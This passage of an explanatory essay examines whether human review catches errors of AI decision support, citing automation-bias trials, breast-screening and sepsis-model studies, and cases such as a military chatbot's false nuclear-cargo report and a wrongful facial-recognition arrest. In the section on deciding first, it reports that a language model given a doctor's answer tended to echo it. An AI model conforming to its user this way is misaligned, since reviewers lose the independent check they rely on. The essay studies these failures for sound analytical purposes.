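so review reduces errors only if $(1-e)s < ec$. If the model is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers correct 40% of its errors, they must spoil fewer than 2.1% of its right answers. The more accurate the model is, the less room reviewers have for mistakes of their own.

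Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The experiments gave 370 effect sizes, measured as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. On average, the combination did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone ($g = -0.23$, 95% confidence interval $-0.39$ to $-0.07$).

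The loss occurred in tasks where people chose among fixed options ($g = -0.27$), as in triage or bail decisions. For tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive ($g = 0.19$), but it rested on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance.

It mattered even more who was better at the task. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both ($g = 0.46$). Where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone ($g = -0.54$). One team ran the same experiment on different tasks and got both results:

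| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own opinion. If so, human review helps least where an institution has bought a model because it outperforms the staff.

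The same three researchers have since built a self-updating meta-analysis of generative AI, which uses AI agents to find studies and extract data. Its October 2026 edition (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI ($g = -0.35$). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to $-0.20$ without the outliers. The researchers also did only small checks of the agents' work. Still, the two analyses have almost no studies in common and cover different technology, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence about the average effect.

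Some results are clearly better than the average. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI-supported reading or with standard double reading. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support.

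Language models have a weaker record. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave GPT-4 to half of 50 physicians working on written cases. By Sánchez's account, the physicians' median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that a radiologist can check a marked spot on an image at a glance, but checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes about as much reasoning as making one. This explanation fits both results, though nobody has tested it directly.

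### What happens when the advice is wrong?

Researchers measure automation bias by giving people wrong advice on purpose. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received unmodified recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Physicians could choose whether to consult the recommendations, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician.

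The control group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. This figure includes both the harm from bad advice and the loss of the good advice that the control group had. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

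In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician treated three patients unaided and then six with AI predictions. When the predictions were wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 50% of the time, compared with 62% unaided. Because the unaided cases came first, practice or fatigue could account for some of the difference.

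Experience reduces the effect but does not remove it. Sánchez describes a study by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

These experiments probably exaggerate the danger in ordinary use. Dratsch's suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 test cases, much more often than those of real products, and no patient's health depended on the answers. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, an invented AI was wrong about 3 of 21 eardrum images, and overall accuracy still rose from 64% to 75%. (Participants had already seen the images once, which may have helped.)

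*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared specialists' notes from real clinics on patients with and without a chatbot's help. It found no detectable difference, so the doctors apparently weren't copying the chatbot's text. This is somewhat reassuring, but the trial didn't test how doctors would respond to a wrong assessment.

Automation bias may not be specific to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by about the same amount in both cases. A hospital that replaced its model with a senior colleague's opinion would therefore have much the same problem if the nurse saw that opinion before making their own judgment.

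### Why the reviewer is not an independent check

As with two models, a hospital can't multiply its model's miss rate by its radiologists' to estimate how often both will miss the same finding, because their misses usually aren't independent.

Seeing the machine's answer changes what the reviewer does. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. A hospital that used the unaided figure would expect reviewers to miss 29% of these cancers, when the true share was 61%. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the exact figures may not carry over to routine screening.

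The second is that people and models find the same cases hard. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the developers of an AI system had eight pathologists diagnose the same cases with and without it, four weeks apart. The system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the assisted pathologist gave the same wrong answer in 93 of them. The unaided diagnosis was also wrong in 81 of those 93 and right in the other 12.

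Review therefore caught at most 27 of the 120 errors. By the formula above, review reduces the total number of errors only if reviewers change fewer than 27 of the system's 5,144 right answers to wrong ones, or about one in 190. Hiding the AI's answer until the pathologists had given their own could have prevented the 12 errors. It would probably have done little about the other 81, which needed a different test or a pathologist with different expertise.

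Reviewers are also poor judges of whether AI has helped them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 65 of 185 medical students became more accurate with AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, so how influenced a student felt did not indicate whether the AI had helped.

### Reviewers also reject right advice

Warning reviewers to be sceptical could reduce automation bias, but it may also make them overrule the model when it is right. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* measured such overruling for Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Examiners disregarded a correct suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases, and reached the right diagnosis despite a wrong suggestion in only 5%. They were right in 74% of cases overall,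 and the reported figures imply that accepting every suggestion would have raised this to about 85%. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis that the AI supported.

Clinicians diagnosing ear diseases did better in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, where they made 1,300 assessments, first alone and then with an AI recommendation. With the recommendation, they corrected 384 of their own errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. But they also rejected 104 recommendations that contradicted their own diagnosis, and their final diagnosis was wrong in 71 of those cases. Professors rejected such recommendations more often than junior doctors did, and were right in 11 of their 26 rejections.

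How often reviewers overrule a model is a poor measure of how accurate their decisions are. A nurse who overrules 5% of labels may be catching every error or changing correct labels at random. The hospital can tell which only by finding out afterwards whether the nurse or the model was right.

### Do reviewers lose their skills?

Reviewers who rely on a system for months may become less able to work without it. In 2025 Budzyń and others published a study of colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Sánchez reports that the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the fall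 is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Nineteen experienced doctors performed these examinations, so lack of basic training can't explain the fall. But the study was observational and didn't randomise patients or periods. Doctors may have used the AI for patients they thought more likely to have adenomas, which would leave fewer to find in the other examinations. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss lasts. Sánchez found no other direct evidence on the question and treats the result as an early signal.

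Detection improves when the AI is switched on, rising from 40.4% of patients to 54.8% in one randomised trial and from 20.3% to 29.1% in another. A clinic that always has the AI available may still detect more than it would without it, even if the loss of skill is real. The loss matters most when the system is out of service, when it abstains, or when a doctor has to recognise that it is wrong.

### Which remedies work?

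**Deciding first.** If the nurse records her own judgement before the screen shows a label, the label can't affect that judgement. Everett and colleagues tested whether the order matters with 70 doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors scored 75% on their own, 82% when they answered first and then saw the model's analysis, and 85% when they saw the analysis first. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, and the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about ten points. The researchers planted no errors in the model's analysis, so the trial didn't test how well either order protects against wrong advice.

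The trial revealed an unexpected problem in the group that answered first. Doctors pasted their answers into the model along with the case, and the model then tended to agree with them, so its answers were not independent of theirs. In a sample of cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model went first. A hospital can avoid this by running the model on the case alone and showing its answer only after the doctor has committed to one. The hospital would then also have a record of every disagreement and could send those cases to a third person.

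**Explanations.** The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help reviewers spot bad machine reasoning. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour's group, in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations didn't eliminate the harm. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 edition, studies with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone, but this was an exploratory comparison of different experiments, so other differences between them may account for the result.

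Whether an explanation helps a reviewer catch errors probably depends on the kind of explanation. Many explanations are approximations that a second program computes after the prediction, and Sánchez notes that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output. A quotation from a patient's record is more useful because the nurse can look it up.

**Prediction sets.** A set of possible diagnoses gives the reviewer alternatives to consider, instead of encouraging her to agree with a single answer. But if she treats the set as complete, she will misdiagnose every case in which the true diagnosis is missing from it. The benefit depends on whether doctors keep considering diagnoses outside the set, and the results of the next remedy suggest that they may not.

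**Sending only doubtful cases to people.** Designers of systems that abstain usually assume that people will then decide as they would have without an AI. Jabbour and colleagues tested this assumption. For about half of their clinicians, the system withheld its wrong predictions and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. It also withheld a few correct predictions, to imitate an imperfect filter.

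| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed the excess of unneeded treatments, but clinicians still failed to give needed ones about as often as when they saw wrong advice. They may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though each had confirmed in writing that it didn't mean that. Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before showed almost none of this effect, but they also differed in other ways, such as being older.

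Real filters will usually do worse, because Jabbour's team knew the true diagnoses and could withhold every wrong prediction, whereas a hospital can withhold only the low-confidence ones. A wrong prediction made with high confidence, like the one about the woman with the aching jaw, would still reach the nurse.

**Warnings about individual cases.** *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result. In this study, 72 physicians with AI training received six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher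 than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. More importantly, the researchers planted the errors. Other language models can probably spot a planted error more easily than one they would make themselves, so a traffic light might stay green for many of ChatGPT's own mistakes.

An institution can give the person and the machine different parts of the task instead of having the person check a complete answer. In triage, for example, the nurse could record how ill the patient looks, and a model could combine that with the vital signs. In the 2026 meta-analysis, arrangements that divided the task did better than other arrangements, relative both to people alone and to whichever was better alone, the person or the machine. This comparison was also exploratory.

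### Can a requirement for human oversight do harm?

Many policies allow a government agency to use an algorithm on the condition that a person oversees or controls the final decision, but legislators have rarely examined whether people can do this. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that if people can't, the requirement shields the algorithm from scrutiny without fixing its flaws. An agency can answer critics of a faulty risk score by pointing out that a caseworker makes the decision, even if the caseworker almost always follows the score.

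The caseworker may then also take the blame. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column in The Straits Times, cites Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the responsibility when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The column adds that military systems can now generate targets so quickly that it is unclear how much control the people who approve them really have.

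Defenders of human review can reply that people often know things the model doesn't. A nurse can see that a patient is grey and sweating, and a caseworker can phone a claimant and learn that last month's income was a one-off payment. Most experiments exclude such information because participants work from a written case and can't question or examine anyone. These experiments may therefore underestimate what reviewers contribute in practice.

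Having information the model lacks may help reviewers catch its errors, but it isn't enough. The clinicians in Jabbour's study had each patient's medical history and physical examination findings, neither of which the model had used, and wrong predictions still made them less accurate. Reviewers also have to use that information, which is easier if they write down their own assessment before they see the model's.

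The other reply is that a person can be held to account. A claimant can demand reasons from a named official and challenge them, whereas responsibility for a model's output is spread among its developers, the agency that bought it and the staff who use it. This is a good reason to keep a person in charge even when review catches few errors. But it is fair to blame that person only if she had the time, information and authority to decide differently. Accountability also doesn't answer Green's main point, since an official who can explain her decisions may still be relying on a faulty score. An agency that presents human review as protection against the model's errors should be able to show how many of those errors its reviewers correct and how many correct outputs they wrongly change.

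## What has happened where such systems are in use?

Experiments with planted errors measure how people respond to wrong advice, but not how often systems in daily use give wrong advice or how often the surrounding layers stop it. Measuring those rates requires examining every case in some population, including those where nothing seemed to go wrong. Medicine has a few such studies. For police forces, benefit agencies and armed forces, the public mostly knows of individual cases that came to light because they went badly.

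### A sepsis alarm that missed two cases in three

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and patients do better if they get antibiotics early. Epic, whose software holds the records of many American hospitals, supplied a model that recalculated each inpatient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals were using it when Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* in 2021. They checked the model's scores against 38,455 stays in their own hospital, using an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended.

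| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Even these figures overstate its usefulness, because an alert helps only when doctors would otherwise have treated the patient late. In 660 of the 843 sepsis cases with an alert, the patient got antibiotics in time anyway. The alert might have helped the other 183 patients, who made up 7% of everyone with sepsis.

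Epic objected that the Michigan group hadn't tuned the model, as hospitals are supposed to do before using it. Tuning the threshold would have changed the balance between misses and false alarms. The other main result, a 0.63 probability that the model ranks a patient with sepsis above one without, doesn't depend on any threshold, so tuning it couldn't have changed that result. In Epic's own documents, that probability was 0.76 to 0.83.

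A second Michigan study, published in 2024, suggests one reason for the gap. Over about 77,000 stays, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole stay. The figure fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, hardly better than chance, when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Ordering a blood culture is a sign that the doctor already suspects an infection, so the model's scores apparently depended in part on doctors' existing suspicions.

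Epic announced a redesigned version in 2022, with a different definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before use. The Michigan figures do not apply to this version, and less evidence about it appears to be public. Local training should reduce the harm from distribution shift, but it also means each hospital runs a slightly different model, so a good result at one is weaker evidence about another.

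### Recalls of medical devices

Records from the US Food and Drug Administration cover more systems, but in less detail. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and his co-authors matched 950 authorised devices with the agency's list of recalls. Sixty of the devices, or 6%, accounted for 182 recalls. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were concentrated among devices with little or no reported clinical testing.

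The 6% is the share of devices recalled, not the rate of errors among patients. A recall can be anything from a software update to withdrawal from the market, and it depends on somebody noticing the fault. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but had more than 90% of the recalls. Their products may be worse, or may have more users to find the faults.

### Breast screening in Sweden

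The best evidence of benefit comes from MASAI, the Swedish screening trial described in the previous section, which found a higher detection rate and a lower workload. In the standard arm, two radiologists read every mammogram. The other arm tested a particular arrangement of layers, in which software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and showed the radiologists its marks. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

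Among the first 80,033 women in the trial, Sánchez reports detection rates of 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. Chance could just about explain that difference, so the researchers claimed only that detection hadn't fallen. False positives were 1.5% in both arms. In the full trial, detection was 29% higher with AI, and *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 51%.

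Finding more cancers at screening is not enough to show a benefit, because some might never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. In January 2026, the researchers reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, describes this as a 12% reduction that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial met its aim of showing that AI-supported reading was at most 20% worse.

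Sensitivity, the share of cancers found at screening, rose by 6.7 percentage points. The other figures show where this comes from:

$$\frac{6.4}{6.4+1.55} \approx 80.5\%, \qquad \frac{5.0}{5.0+1.76} \approx 74\%.$$

Most of the rise comes from extra cancers found at screening. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only about 0.2. The rest of the extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, or never. The panel believes the extra cancers reflect a real benefit, since most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That seems plausible, though most harmless cancers would also be expected to be small. Counting deaths would settle the question, but that will take many more years.

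### Why a good trial guarantees nothing for one woman

Screening in the AI arm still missed one cancer in five. About one woman in 650 later had an interval cancer, and her screening result had looked the same as everybody else's.

The trial also can't show who benefited. Per 100,000 women, interval cancers fell from 176 to 155. The new arrangement may have prevented 21 and caused none, or it may have prevented 60 and caused 39, for instance where a second radiologist would have seen a tumour that the software scored as low risk. The totals would be the same either way, and because each woman had her mammogram read under only one arrangement, nobody can observe what would have happened to her under the other. The totals are what matter to a health service choosing between the two arrangements, but for a particular woman they show only that the odds are good.

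Norwegian data show how the second possibility could arise. *Performance across different versions* compared two versions of a screening model, one of them the version used in MASAI. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. Under the Swedish rule, the other 55% would have gone to a single reader. The update improved the software only on cancers that radiologists already find, not on those they miss, as one would expect if the same tumours are hard for radiologists and software to detect.

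In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the screening images of 46 women with interval cancers and found no sign of cancer in 19 of them, even in hindsight. An AI model marked the right spot in 16 of the 46 and the wrong place in 11 others. When the model gives a high score but marks the wrong place, the case looks like a success in a table of scores, but the mark directs the radiologist's attention to healthy tissue.

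The result also depends as much on how the reading is organised as on the software. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, the radiologists didn't see the AI's results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that any examination above a set score went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had picked it out. That keeps the layers more independent than in MASAI. Replacing one of the two radiologists with AI raised detection by only 4%, with a confidence interval from no change to 9% more. In a Korean study where one radiologist read each image, AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence* pools the three studies, gets an interval from 17% lower to 55% higher, and advises readers not to use the pooled figure because the studies were designed to answer different questions. A clinic that buys the MASAI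 software but changes who reads what can't assume it will get the same result.

### A ship's cargo

No comparable trial exists for the next four cases. The first comes from *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN investigation that many other outlets retold. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command put information about a Chinese ship's manifest into a chatbot, which identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

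According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely. They discovered that the chatbot had played a part in it and that the identification was wrong. One source said the report "almost started a war".

Nobody has reported an attack, though one was possible in principle because the chatbot drew partly on open sources, where anybody can publish. Accounts differ on how it got the classified material. Ynetnews describes a system that combined public information with government databases, whereas in The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* the analyst supplied both. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because in the first version the error could have begun when the system retrieved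 the wrong record, while in the second the chatbot probably misread material the analyst already had.

The analyst, whoever received the report, and the officers who planned the operation all stood between the chatbot and the ship. The second use of AI probably weakened all the later checks, because a report in the official format, unlike a chatbot's answer, looks like the work of an analyst who has weighed the sources. Officials told CNN that there is no single standard for checking AI output, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*.

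Thorne argues in *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust* that the people in the loop became another stage through which the error passed. That is true of the analyst and the first readers, but the officials who finally caught the error were also people in the loop. They had time to check, unlike the Patriot missile crews who, as Thorne recalls, accepted a false classification in 2003 and shot down two allied aircraft. The accounts don't explain why the officials took a second look. If it was a routine check before boarding, the layers of defence worked, though late, but if someone just happened to be suspicious, the layers failed and the ship was lucky.

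The articles all rely on one investigation with anonymous sources, so the evidence is weaker than their number suggests. Four people told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship, and Hindustan Times attributes the details about boarding parties and aircraft to two of them. CNN could not establish what the cargo was or which chatbot the analyst used. Neither the Pentagon nor the Hawaii command where the information originated responded.

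### A face match

In 2025, police arrested Angela Lipps of Tennessee at gunpoint while she was looking after four grandchildren. She spent five months in jail over frauds in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, and left jail on 24 December. Maria Lungu and Steven Johnson of the University of Virginia report in Salon that facial recognition software had wrongly connected her with the crimes.

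There is no sign that anyone attacked the software. The real fraudster was trying to deceive banks and had no reason to want a match with Lipps in particular.

On paper, she had more protection than most patients do. A detective had to judge the match, a court had to issue a warrant, and two states had to arrange her transfer. According to press reports, the detective compared the surveillance pictures with her driving licence and social media photographs and concluded from her face, build and hair that she was the suspect. This check is much weaker than it appears. A face search searches a huge number of photographs for the people who look most like the suspect, so even a wrong candidate will nearly always resemble the suspect, and comparing the pictures again repeats the software's test. The warrant and the transfer then relied on the detective's conclusion.

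The case ended because her lawyer obtained bank records showing that she was in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. The police could have requested such records before the arrest, and the check would have taken days instead of months.

### A bag of crisps

On 20 October 2025, a student was sitting outside his Baltimore-area high school after football practice when a surveillance system classified the Doritos bag in his pocket as a gun. Officers arrived with weapons drawn, made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him. It was an ordinary error, and nobody has suggested that anyone was trying to fool the system.

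In this case a layer did catch the error. The principal wrote to parents that the school district's security staff had reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming that there was no weapon. She had not realised this when she reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. The reviewers were right, quick and authorised to overrule the system, but their decision didn't reach the person who was about to act. The alert would still count as corrected in a calculation of how often reviewers correct errors.

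The reviewers matter more here than in most systems because guns are rare. Suppose a district's cameras raise one alert a week, and a real gun appears in front of them once a year. Even if the system catches that gun, 51 of its 52 alerts are false. Lungu and Johnson point out that vendors or agencies choose the alert threshold, usually without the public knowing. A district can reasonably choose a low threshold to avoid missing a gun, but only if somebody checks the picture before armed officers respond.

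### Medicare approvals in six states

In the fourth case, it isn't clear that the system was wrong. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people over 65, has begun a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors there need advance approval for 15 kinds of treatment, and AI from private companies assesses their requests. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) describes Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old from Seattle with a painful spinal condition. The programme refused him a steroid injection three times, although his doctors sent more documentation. After the third refusal, he learned that AI had made the decision.

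The agency that runs Medicare, however, says it chose the 15 treatments because doctors overuse them or because they have a history of fraud and waste. It cites an estimate that Medicare spent up to $5.8 billion in 2022 on services of minimal benefit. Doctors are supposed to get an answer within 72 hours. If the AI refuses a treatment, a clinician at the company must review the refusal.

Both accounts may be accurate. A clinician may have reviewed and upheld each refusal Magnuson received. In that case, he was wrong to think that no person was involved, and the agency's safeguard didn't change the outcome for him. Nobody has published enough to tell whether the injection would have helped him. The clinician who reviews refusals also works for the company whose AI issued them, and Medicare pays these companies a share of the spending they avert. This is a poor arrangement for an independent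 check, though it doesn't prove bad faith.

The delay is easier to judge. The policy director of Washington's medical association told Knowles that some patients had waited four weeks or more. Under this rule, no person reviews approvals. That is sensible if the aim is to protect patients from refusals, but it means the pilot's layers check only for wrong refusals, not wrong approvals. No attack has come to light here either, but a doctor who learned which phrases lead to approval would have an obvious motive to use them, and probably nobody would notice.

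### How many attacks are on record?

None of the four cases involved a known attack. There also appears to be no public, confirmed case of someone changing a real patient's diagnosis, a bail decision or a military target by manipulating a model, its input or its training data.

Two documented frauds come close to an attack on decision support, both against automated identity checks. One is the deepfake fraud against a Chinese tax office that Raff and colleagues examined. In the other, US prosecutors charged a New Jersey man in 2022 with obtaining about $2.5 million in unemployment benefits, partly by wearing wigs in selfies that software compared with his forged driving licences. These attacks changed official decisions and involved money. But the systems they deceived were checking who somebody was, which is a narrower task than advising on what should happen to that person.

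Demonstrations show that attacks are technically possible, even though real cases are lacking. In 2019 Yisroel Mirsky and others intercepted CT scans on a hospital's network, with its permission. In a separate test they used a neural network to add or remove signs of lung cancer, and radiologists who didn't know about the tampering misdiagnosed nearly all the altered scans.

One explanation is that such attacks are rare because, as Raff and colleagues argue, criminals usually have easier options.

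The other explanation is that nobody notices, because a successful attack leaves behind a wrong decision that looks like an ordinary error. In the imaginary hospital's quiet year, attackers caused 80 of its 5,075 wrong decisions. If the hospital investigated one wrong decision in a hundred, and its investigators recognised one in five of the attacks they examined, they would find an attack about once every six years. Most such hospitals would then have nothing to report in a given year, even though each had suffered 80 successful attacks.

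The same numbers set a limit on this explanation. If a thousand hospitals were all under attack at that rate and investigated that carefully, they would find about 160 attacks a year in total, and some would surely become public. The lack of known attacks is therefore some evidence against widespread attacks, provided that somebody is looking, but very weak evidence against a few well-chosen ones. None of the accounts of the four cases above mentions that anyone checked for tampering, so even there "no known attack" means little more than that the error had a sufficient ordinary explanation.

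### What news reports leave out

All four cases became news because something went wrong, so they can't show how often things go wrong. Lipps was jailed after one wrong match among an unknown number of face searches, some of which led police to the right person. The cases also can't show whether people make fewer mistakes without these systems, since witnesses also pick out innocent people and analysts working without a chatbot also misread manifests.

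Whether an error comes to light also depends on its kind. In all four cases the system reported a threat or a match, or refused something, and the person harmed could complain. The sepsis model mainly failed by not raising alerts, and only a study of every hospital stay revealed the 1,709 missed cases. The press usually reports misses only after a disaster. In January 2025, for example, an AI gun-detection system failed to detect the weapon before a fatal shooting at a Nashville high school.

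Published accounts leave out the errors that a layer catches quietly. If the Baltimore-area principal had seen the cancellation, the student would have gone home and the alert would not have become news. The ship case became public only because people who knew about it talked to reporters. The Indian Express reports that one of CNN's sources said similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, but the source gave no number. A reader who knows only the published failures will underestimate both how often the layers work and how often they are needed.

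The institutions could supply much of this missing information from their own records. A school district can count how many alerts its staff cancelled last year and how many of those cancellations came too late. Medicare's contractors know how many of the AI's refusals their clinicians reversed.

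## How much evidence would show that a system is reliable enough?

An institution that counts the errors in its own records also needs to know how many cases it must count. Suppose the imaginary hospital uses a model to recommend painkiller doses for children. Pharmacists check every recommendation, and the hospital wants to show that fewer than one in 1,000 is dangerous. If the true rate of dangerous doses were $p$, and the cases were independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ cases would be $(1-p)^n$. The hospital needs enough cases to bring this chance down to 5%:

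$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

Showing that the rate of dangerous doses is below one in 1,000 requires 2,995 cases without a dangerous dose, and showing that it is below one in a million requires about three million. At 40 prescriptions a day, the smaller test would take 75 days and the larger one 205 years.

A test that allows one dangerous dose needs about 4,740 cases to support the one-in-1,000 claim, and a test that allows two needs about 6,300. The hospital has to choose how many to allow before the test starts, because extending the test whenever a dangerous dose turns up gives a bad model extra chances to pass.

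The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It is not the probability that a system that passed is below the limit, which also depends on how good such systems usually are. Suppose vendors submit 100 dosing models, of which 10 never recommend a dangerous dose and 90 do so once in 1,000 cases. All 10 safe models pass, along with four or five of the others, so nearly a third of the models that pass sometimes recommend a dangerous dose.

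### Why testing can't show very low failure rates

Civil aviation requires some systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this isn't an absurd demand, since it still leaves a probability of about 0.1 that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft will have at least one such failure over 30 years. The difficulty is in showing that a system meets it. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the system and has seen it run for $t_0$ hours without failure, they calculate that the probability of another $t$ hours without failure is

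$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After a year without failure, the system has only an even chance of running for another year without one. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours would require a billion hours of testing without failure, or about 114,000 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to see a failure when testing several copies of a system at once. If the system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, seeing one failure would take about 114,000 years on average with ten copies and 114 years with 10,000.

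Finding and fixing faults doesn't show that a system is reliable enough, because the common faults turn up first and later fixes improve reliability less. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also add a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the program for a long time again.

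Decision support needs fewer tests than flight control because it makes fewer decisions. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could check even their very strict target in about 16 months. But they add that someone must also determine whether each answer is right. Doctors took 11 minutes per case in Everett's trial of diagnosis with a language model. At that rate, one doctor working full-time would need about 300 years to check three million triage labels.

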